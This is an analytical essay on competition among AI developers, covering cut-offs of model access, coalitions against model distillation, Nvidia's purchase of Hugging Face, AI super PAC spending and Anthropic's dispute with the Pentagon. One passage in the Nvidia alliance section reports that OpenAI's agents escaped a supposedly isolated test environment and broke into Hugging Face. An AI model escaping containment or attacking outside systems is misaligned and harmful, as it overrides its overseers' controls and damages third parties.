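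A simpler explanation is that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. If OpenAI had let the deadline pass, it would have had to serve a company it distrusted on terms written for a different owner. Giving notice preserved its right to leave and gave SpaceX a reason to renegotiate. The long notice period, the extension and the new protections all fit this explanation, although OpenAI may also have intended to leave in August.

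OpenAI hasn't explained its reversal beyond mentioning technical progress. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays some guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-center customer. SpaceX was looking for such customers. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a startup that builds open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month.

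Whether OpenAI benefited overall depends mostly on the unpublished protections. If they prevent SpaceX from training Grok on OpenAI's output, the threat was probably worth a few months of lost Astra sales. If they are weak, OpenAI mainly showed its other customers that it might withdraw its service when they change owners.

### Why Anthropic stayed in Cursor

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by promising Cursor more computing power for Claude. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said he was excited about what Cursor would do at SpaceX. A year before the announcement, Anthropic had restricted Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI might buy the company, and seven months before it, Anthropic had blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor.

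One difference is that Anthropic had since become a tenant of SpaceX, which could end the data-center lease on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic had cut off Cursor, it would have risked losing that computing power. SpaceX also had reason to keep serving Anthropic, because Claude was important to Cursor's users and Anthropic's rent was important to SpaceX's revenue. This mutual dependence made both companies more careful.

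Cursor was also a very large customer, and Grok, a weaker competitor, threatened Anthropic less than OpenAI did. Profit alone could therefore explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. Still, Windsurf had nothing comparable to offer, and the contrast suggests that a customer is safer when its supplier needs something from it.

None of the four companies that lost access or received notice appears to have complained to a competition regulator. In August 2025, xAI filed an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. It filed nothing similar when it lost access to Claude a few months later, presumably because building or buying a replacement was faster.

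### A common defense against copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people, that the three were sharing information to detect distillation attempts. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

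Pooling information helps because a copier can spread its work over many accounts and several companies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Once Anthropic blocks such an account, its owner can turn to ChatGPT or Gemini. If Anthropic describes the pattern it noticed to OpenAI and Google, they may recognize the same customer sooner.

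This arrangement meets the definition of a rival coalition because its members share information that each would normally keep to itself and use it to limit other developers. The accusations of copying came before the reported collaboration and clearly explain it. Each company would have fought copying on its own, but without the copying they would have had no reason to pool this information.

Free-riding is also less of a problem here than in most coalitions. A company gives up very little by sharing a description of a suspicious account, and the others can stop sharing with a member that contributes nothing. The information is narrow enough that sharing it carries fairly little antitrust risk. An agreement on prices, or on which ordinary customers to refuse, would be much harder to defend.

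xAI distilled OpenAI's models too, as Musk admitted, but OpenAI dealt with that itself. It could use a contract and a US court against an American company. Against a developer in China, it can do little except detect the copying and block the accounts, so help from other developers is worth more.

The coalition doesn't seem to have hurt the Chinese developers much. In late 2026, open models were still close behind the best closed ones, and Moonshot's models were much cheaper than Anthropic's. The Chinese developers might have closed more of the gap if the three American companies had not cooperated, but nobody outside those companies can tell how much copying they prevented. If the accusations are true, the Chinese developers may well have gained more from copying than they lost from the response.

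### The alliance that Nvidia leads

In July 2026, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026) reports that these three developers of closed models were not members. It isn't clear whether they declined to join or Nvidia didn't invite them.

The alliance followed an attack by OpenAI's agents, which escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download open models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, and Uko wrote about the alliance on 27 July. Recruiting more than 30 companies in eleven days would be difficult, so Nvidia may well have started recruiting before the attack. If so, the attack would explain the alliance's timing and emphasis on security,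 and Nvidia's commercial interest would explain the other aspects of the alliance.

Nvidia has an interest in the success of open models because most people who run them use its chips, while the three closed developers all use or are designing alternatives. If these three served nearly all AI users, Nvidia would depend on a few powerful customers that were becoming less reliant on its chips. Successful open models would give it thousands of smaller customers with less bargaining power.

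Nvidia therefore has reason to promote open models regardless of how the closed developers behave. It also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would lose money if the alliance seriously harmed them. Its support for the alliance looks like a supplier widening its market, much as Google did with Android, and only slightly like balancing against a threat. The number of members is weak evidence either way, since a company can often join such an alliance while committing almost nothing. Stronger evidence of balancing would be members giving up sales to the three developers or paying for a competing model that none of them could profit from alone.

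### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Nvidia made a much more expensive commitment to open models on 3 September, when it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Hugging Face's annualized revenue had recently risen by half to $150 million, according to a headline published with The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, so Nvidia was paying about 86 times revenue. When SpaceX obtained its option on Cursor, a fast-growing company in a very profitable market, the price was about 30 times Cursor's revenue.

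Such a price makes sense mainly if Nvidia values Hugging Face's position as the place where developers choose models and the provider of free software that runs them on different kinds of chips. As owner, Nvidia could make its own chips the easiest to use, delay improvements for AMD's or Google's, or study which models were gaining users. The purchase could pay off even if Nvidia did none of this, because a more active market for open models would increase demand for its chips.

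Other chip companies had an interest in keeping Hugging Face neutral. Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel, IBM and Qualcomm all invested in it alongside Nvidia in 2023, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Any that still held shares when Nvidia bought the company stood to almost triple their money, which weakened their motive to resist. This fits the theory, in which firms often sell to a leader they could have opposed.

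Nvidia met more resistance when it agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly every phone, for $40 billion. Qualcomm and other companies that licensed those designs objected, the US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop the purchase, and Nvidia gave up two months later. Arm's customers had spent years building products around its designs and couldn't quickly switch to others. Hugging Face's users could leave far more easily if Nvidia broke its promise, because open models are files that anyone can copy to another website.

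Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, suggests that a platform's owner can keep it open to competitors and still benefit from being the first to see what users need. Many programmers threatened to leave when the purchase was announced in 2018, but Microsoft kept the site open and GitHub continued to grow. Three years later, Microsoft launched its Copilot coding assistant through GitHub, which gave it a head start in that market.

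### Sharing technical standards

Anthropic and OpenAI helped found the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, four months after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The foundation manages free technical standards for AI agents and is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Bloomberg were also early members.

Three companies contributed the first projects:

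- Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an AI model to other software and data.
- OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for the instructions that tell a coding agent how to work on a project.
- Block, a payments company, gave goose, a free program for running AI agents.

Outsiders can use the foundation's standards too, so it isn't aimed at any company. Ordinary commercial interest explains the foundation well. A common standard lets a company that sells accounting software build one connection that works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, instead of a separate one for each, so each developer's agents can do more. OpenAI and Google had both adopted Anthropic's protocol by the spring of 2025, months before the foundation existed and before Anthropic cut OpenAI off.

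Anthropic gave up control of a successful standard, but its competitors might have been reluctant to depend on a protocol that Anthropic could later change to suit itself. Giving the protocol away made it more likely that the industry would keep using a design Anthropic knew well. JVC's openness won partners for VHS in much the same way.

Common standards also make it easier to switch models. A customer that connects its software through a shared protocol doesn't have to rebuild those connections when it moves from Claude to Gemini. The foundation's members may therefore have made it harder to mistreat customers, although that probably wasn't their main purpose.

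### Does antitrust law do too little?

Brookings argues that US law leaves the makers of AI tools exposed. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its service to "build a competing product or service" without its approval. Since Anthropic sells tools for coding, legal work and finance, it could apply that rule to many of its customers. Google and OpenAI have narrower rules against using their services or output to develop competing models.

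A customer that loses access has little legal recourse. Under a Supreme Court decision, even a monopolist doesn't necessarily break the law by refusing to deal with a competitor. A company refused by all three developers could sue them for a boycott if they had agreed to refuse it, but it would have a much weaker case if each had decided separately, even though it would lose the same access to models.

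The market is concentrated enough to make this possible. Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on AI models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when the squares of all companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 2,770.

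Brookings also gives the main counterargument, that refusing to deal hurts a rival only if it has no alternative. When the article came out in March 2026, the latest models from all three developers were about equally good at coding, so a company that lost access to one could use another. If all three refused, it could turn to a Chinese open model such as GLM-5, which was much cheaper and nearly as capable. Market shares were also changing quickly, and OpenAI had only recently lost its lead to Anthropic.

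The disputes of 2025 and 2026 mostly support this reply, but they weren't very severe tests. OpenAI and xAI made their own models, and OpenAI's models handled only about a twentieth of Cursor's traffic. Losing Claude would have been much more serious for Cursor, which had built its product largely on Anthropic's models. Windsurf is the closest example of a small company losing the model its users most wanted. It kept operating, but Google and Cognition divided it between them before it had much time to show whether it could survive alone.

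Competition among suppliers may therefore protect a tool maker's access to a good model but not its independence. Cursor and Windsurf both became part of larger companies, though for several reasons. The threat of a cut-off could also discourage people from starting companies, and a list of disputes would not include companies that were never started.

Brookings favors a proposal by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator to ban unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar situations. This would probably require a new law, which Brookings considers unlikely to pass in the current political climate. The rule would also be difficult to apply. Under it, Anthropic would probably have had to treat Windsurf like Cursor, at least until a sale to OpenAI went through. OpenAI could argue that SpaceX was in a different situation from other customers because one of Musk's companies had admitted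 to copying OpenAI's models. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI was protecting its models or Codex, though it may have wanted to protect both.

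## Campaign money and government contracts

Only Congress or a state legislature can pass laws on how AI developers treat their customers or how carefully they build their models. In 2025 and 2026, AI investors and executives tried to influence who would sit in Congress by giving to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Meanwhile, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over how the military could use Claude. Motives are somewhat easier to judge here than in chip deals because several parties said openly whom they opposed.

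### One federal rule or many state rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some AI companies and investors prefer a federal law that overrides state law (preemption). In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, so anyone who wanted a reliable override still needed Congress to pass one.

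Amodei had called the ban "too blunt" in June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*. He didn't oppose federal rules in general, and in 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments should be able to verify developers' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how strict the federal rules would be, and less about which level of government should act. If a weak federal law overrode state laws, developers would have fewer duties than under state laws alone.

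Both sides also had money at stake. Investors in young companies worry about the cost of complying with many different state rules. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it asks for, but strict rules might hurt its smaller competitors more because they can less easily pay for testing. Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic funds, also supports export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

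### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote, with around $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as light regulation under a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm owns part of OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, each gave $25 million. The network announced that donors had committed $140 million in all, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

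Within the network, American Mission supports Republicans, Think Big supports Democrats, and an offshoot called Build American AI campaigns on the issue itself. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the strategy to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent some of it to punish candidates who wanted strict rules, and gave to allies in both parties.

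Such a fund resembles the idle capacity that, in theories of entry deterrence, a firm keeps to discourage rivals from entering its market. If legislators expect a bill to bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, some will drop it before the fund spends anything. But they have to believe the threat. In November 2025, Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

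### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First later in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. They also set up one super PAC for each party, alongside the nonprofit Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

Anthropic gave company money. Its employees personally gave another $5.29 million, $3.15 million of it to Public First, according to Transformer, which tracks AI-related donations. Amodei himself gave $1 million, according to Sledge. Brockman, by contrast, gave his own money, and none of these reports lists OpenAI as a donor to Leading the Future, so his donation is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than Anthropic's gifts are of Anthropic's. Many OpenAI employees objected to his donation. The difference might not matter to a legislator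 facing the advertisements.

Sledge also reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections, though it isn't clear whether this condition covered both gifts. Even with such a condition, paying for a nonprofit's staff and public education lets other donors put more of their money into campaigns.

Public First is the strongest example so far of a rival coalition formed in response to another group's move. Its founders set it up after Leading the Future, as a counterweight, and its donors pooled money. Anthropic gave as one reason for its first gift that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts." Anthropic would probably have lobbied for safety rules anyway, since it had already supported SB 53, but it is much less likely that it would have spent $40 million on an outside political group if nobody had funded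 one on the other side.

However, Anthropic was the only large developer in this coalition. Its partners were mostly individuals worried about AI, and they didn't compete with OpenAI. Meta stayed out of both networks and set up its own super PACs, which shows how little the developers had in common politically, even when most of them wanted lighter rules.

### The race over Alex Bores

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Anthropic employees also gave his campaign $263,000 in 80 donations. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

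Public First paid for about 65 percent of this advertising, but its candidate, Bores, lost. One race can't show that the group's money had no effect, since Bores might have done worse without it and voters also had reasons to prefer Lasher that had nothing to do with AI. Still, the two networks' spending of about $23 million on one of 435 House seats comes close to pure rent dissipation, because the winner's views on AI safety weren't very different from the loser's.

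Defeating Bores was useful to Leading the Future mainly as a warning to other legislators, but the campaign also weakened the network's support among donors. OpenAI employees protested so strongly after the race that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million, three times what the network had spent to defeat Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October and ruled out giving again.

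Opponents also organized. Anthropic made its second gift the month after the primary. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June to oppose groups such as Leading the Future. Its organizers must have started work before the votes came in, so they were responding to the campaign against Bores or to Leading the Future in general, not to his defeat.

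### Counting the winners

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress in 2026, and 41 of them won, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These win rates, 85 percent and 59 percent, reflect each group's choice of candidates more than the effect of its spending.

A group that mostly backs favorites can have a high win rate even if its money changes nothing. For example, if it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning without its help and eight who have an even chance, it should expect about 43 of the 48 to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern at Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

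Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (Bloomberg's figure is more than $4.1 million) supporting Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," in a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

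Public First had a poor record in contested races as well. It backed Bores most heavily, and most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost. It did help elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law. Their experience may give them more influence in Congress than their two votes alone would.

Some of Leading the Future's winning candidates may not do what its donors want. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it helped most, called for federal "guardrails."

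### Three totals for the same campaign

Published totals for AI campaign spending differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they cover different things:

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Both networks, primaries only |
| $79 million | White's tracker, as reported by Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| About $117 million | Sum of two figures from NDTV Profit | $63 million by Public First's own count and at least $54 million by Leading the Future |

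The first two are fairly consistent. Sledge's total plus the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent in the general election comes to about $61 million. Public First's own general election spending, late advertisements and smaller super PACs could plausibly account for the other $18 million. White also reports that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, of which crypto accounted for $170 million, leaving $80 million for AI.

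The remaining $38 million is harder to trace. Leading the Future's total may include spending on state races, such as its $2 million for Donalds, which a count of congressional races leaves out. Public First's total may include advertisements about AI policy that don't ask anyone to vote for a candidate. The $79 million is the safest figure for federal races. Judging by that figure, Public First's lead over Leading the Future may be smaller than the gap between the two groups' totals.

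Sledge's total for the Bores race, $21.3 million, is also slightly lower than the $23 million that the other reports' figures add up to. By his count, that primary accounted for 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

None of this spending was very large by the standards of the election. Musk spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent about twice as much as all the AI super PACs combined in White's count.

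### Did the money cause the backlash?

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Bores said after the election that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign." He had an obvious reason to think so, and the timing partly supports him, because the networks' largest advertising campaigns came before the vote.

But much of the anger had other sources. Candidates had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centers by August, according to a CNN count cited in Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Nearly 8 percent of campaign video advertisements mentioned data centers, up from 1 percent a year earlier. Candidates complained about land, water and electricity prices, which would have annoyed residents even if no one had founded a super PAC.

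The Ohio Senate race is a useful test because the AI networks weren't the main spenders there. In August, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee warned in a private memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around" the neck of its candidate, Jon Husted. The state had given data centers $2.5 billion in tax breaks, mostly while Husted was lieutenant governor. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, made them his main issue and won, although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to defeat him.

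Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opponents didn't need a hostile candidate or a wealthy donor to win these votes.

Most of the Republicans Public First supported in close races also lost. Resentment of pro-industry money should not have hurt them, so their losses point to a national swing toward the Democrats. However, some voters may have disliked all AI money regardless of its source, and neither network can rule that out.

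The money probably gave an existing backlash a named target. Both networks evidently feared this, since they stayed out of most contested races in the autumn. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Who gained from the campaign

Leading the Future wanted a federal override of state law but didn't have one by the end of the election. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. That makes strict federal rules easier to block, but an override needs 60 votes too. While Congress passes neither, states can keep regulating, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A stalemate is therefore better for Public First than for Leading the Future.

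Leading the Future probably did worse at its main goal than it would have if it had spent less visibly. Its campaign led Anthropic to fund an opponent, drove away two major donors, and removed one legislator in favor of another with similar views. The group still had just over $20 million, and the members it helped elect may be willing to weaken bills for it. The spending could look better if even a few states dropped AI laws for fear of becoming the next target, but no one has counted the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

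Public First lost its most expensive race and may have spent more than its rival. But if it had held back, Leading the Future would have faced no organized opposition, and Wiener and Rutinel might have had less help. The $40 million was about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so any serious harm to the company would have to come from the politicians it annoyed.

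### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses," according to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control.

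The government argued that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. Anthropic replied that it was declining two uses openly and in advance, as any supplier may. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought a different model, as buyers usually do when they can't agree on terms with a supplier.

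On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic called this unprecedented for an American company and promised to sue. Hegseth did not issue the formal decision until 3 March. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes a brief in which 17 former officials describe this order of events as "conclusion first and justification later."

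The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration began before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action, which came two weeks before the designation. The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use five months before the gift, and the administration's dislike of Anthropic was older still. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had complained in 2025 about its hiring of former Biden officials, and Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. The gift may still have made a compromise less attractive.

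### What OpenAI and other rivals did

Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the talks failed. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the company accepted the "all lawful" standard and relied on existing law and its own technical controls to enforce those limits. Amodei told his staff that the agreement was "safety theater." Altman soon called the deal "sloppy" and said he was revising it.

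OpenAI could hardly have negotiated such a contract in a few hours, so it must have started before Anthropic's talks collapsed. It would probably have taken the work even without the dispute, but the dispute let it replace a competitor. In terms of alliance theory, OpenAI joined the stronger party, even as it told the government that it opposed the designation.

More than 30 employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, took more of a risk by filing a brief supporting Anthropic in their own names. Microsoft filed its own brief, but it had a commercial reason to oppose the ban because it sells Claude to its customers and is itself a military contractor. The employees had little to gain. Their support fits Walt's idea that people combine against whoever seems most threatening, since a government that could blacklist one developer over its contract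 terms could do the same to their employers.

Filing a brief required little commitment, however, and no rival turned down Pentagon business out of sympathy for Anthropic. The coalition offered only legal arguments, which may have helped Anthropic in court but didn't limit what the Pentagon could buy from other companies.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. The law at issue in California covers contracts for military information systems. The one at issue in Washington, D.C., could extend the ban to civilian agencies after a review by several departments, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

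In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model, and had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it. The First Amendment prohibits punishing a company for its opinions.

The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it two to one on 25 September. The law covers the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, so Claude's built-in restrictions could qualify even if Anthropic was honest about them. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat) quotes the judges as holding that the question depends "on what Anthropic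 does, not why Anthropic does it."

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Nearly all software limits what its users can do, so if every such limit counts as manipulation, the government could blacklist almost any supplier. That seems a strange result for a law written to keep out foreign saboteurs. The majority's best answer is that the Pentagon can't inspect a model like Claude well enough to know when it will refuse.

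The rulings conflict only in part. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California findings because the law in their case doesn't require the government to have a good motive. But they also rejected the free speech claim Anthropic made in their case, which is harder to reconcile with Lin's ruling in California.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work. The September ruling doesn't cover other federal agencies.

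### What the dispute cost each side

Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so losing all its government work would cost it at most a few hundred million dollars a year. Yet CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has claimed the blacklisting cost it billions.

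If that is right, most of the loss must come from private customers. Some sell to the Pentagon, and others may avoid a supplier that the government calls dangerous. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic had reason to describe the damage differently to its customers, whom it needed to calm, and in court, where it needed to show serious harm. In March, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) stated that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected. The company's prospectus is more cautious than its claim of billions, telling investors only that it "may experience material revenue losses."

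Revenue grew by 144 percent in the quarter after the designation, so the dispute didn't stop Anthropic from selling. It may have slowed that growth, but it may also have won customers who admired the company's position. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store just after the talks failed. If the billions in losses are real, Anthropic is financially worse off, at least so far, than if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Accepting them would have hurt the company too, because many of its employees and some of its customers chose it for its safety commitments.

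The Pentagon got a supplier that accepted its terms, and it showed other developers what could happen if they refused. It also gave up a model it still seemed to want. The former officials point to its continued interest in Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI gained a contract as a competitor lost out, but was somewhat embarrassed by how quickly it had signed.

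### The warning to investors

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its positions on AI. The risks Anthropic lists are investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa decisions for its staff. It says it expects to continue its political advocacy anyway.

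Companies list nearly every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't sue them for hiding one. SpaceX also warned that it could suffer if its relations with the government got worse. Anthropic's warning is broader because it covers how the government's opinion of the company could affect its private customers. Anthropic can also point to events that have already happened.

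Some of those events don't look like retaliation. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The department may have had a real security concern, given the models' strong hacking abilities. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers the whole industry, so it is weak evidence that the government has singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon's designation is the best evidence of retaliation, since a judge has found that it was meant as punishment.

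The election complicated Anthropic's position. Democrats won control of the House, and several promised to investigate AI companies. They may be friendlier to Anthropic's safety proposals than the administration is, and some owe Public First for its help. But Greg Casar, who leads the party's progressive members in the House, spoke of protecting Americans from "AI billionaires," a group that now includes Amodei. Anthropic also needs many more data centers to use the computing power it has agreed to buy, and politicians who support strict safety rules can still vote against building them.

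## What the companies say about their rivals

Anthropic told investors that it could lose business because of its political positions. AI developers have also explained why they compete so hard and under what conditions they would slow down. The credibility of these statements depends partly on what the companies stood to lose by making false ones.

Private messages are usually the best evidence of motive, because colleagues use them to make plans, and a founder who misleads his partners about a project's purpose may find them working toward a different one. Witnesses in court can be prosecuted for lying, but they have had time to prepare an account that helps their own side. The facts in a prospectus are fairly reliable because investors can sue if they are false, though its long list of warnings is less informative. An executive who exaggerates in a public essay usually risks only embarrassment.

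This order is approximate. Parties to a lawsuit choose which messages to publish, and people flatter each other in private too. A statement that hurts the speaker, such as Musk's admission under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, deserves extra weight wherever it appears.

### Why Musk and Altman founded OpenAI

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, although Musk, an early investor, had tried to stop the sale. In a May 2015 email that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made public, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than google to do it first." They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December with Greg Brockman, several others, and Ilya Sutskever, whom they had recruited from Google.

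The founders kept writing this way after Musk had joined, and they spent money accordingly. This suggests that Altman's email was more than a sales pitch, even though he wanted Musk's support and knew what Musk feared. Around the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers "massive counteroffers," and suggested raising their pay. In February 2016, while approving generous offers to recruits, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress."

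In public, OpenAI's founders spoke of benefiting humanity and didn't present Google as a threat. They announced that donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had suggested that figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He eventually gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI began as a rival coalition, and the evidence that Google provoked it is unusually good. The founders acted after Google bought DeepMind, and they privately named Google as a reason. Musk also gave his money to a nonprofit and received no shares in return. He and OpenAI later disagreed in court about nearly everything, but both published emails that showed the founders' fear of Google.

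It is less clear that Google made an aggressive move. Buying a promising laboratory is ordinary business, and Musk was reacting at least as much to Google's strength and to what he thought DeepMind might do with it. He had given $10 million to AI safety research in January 2015, so he would probably have spent money on AI safety anyway. Without Google's lead, he might have kept funding research instead of helping to start a competing developer.

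### How the founders fell out

By 2017, the founders had concluded that they needed far more money for computing than donors would give. They discussed starting a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to own a majority of it and be its chief executive. Sutskever wrote to him in September, also on Brockman's behalf, objecting that these terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They had founded OpenAI partly to keep DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, from gaining such control.

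Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which he saw as the only way to keep up with Google. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The coalition against Google had split into three companies that competed with Google and with one another.

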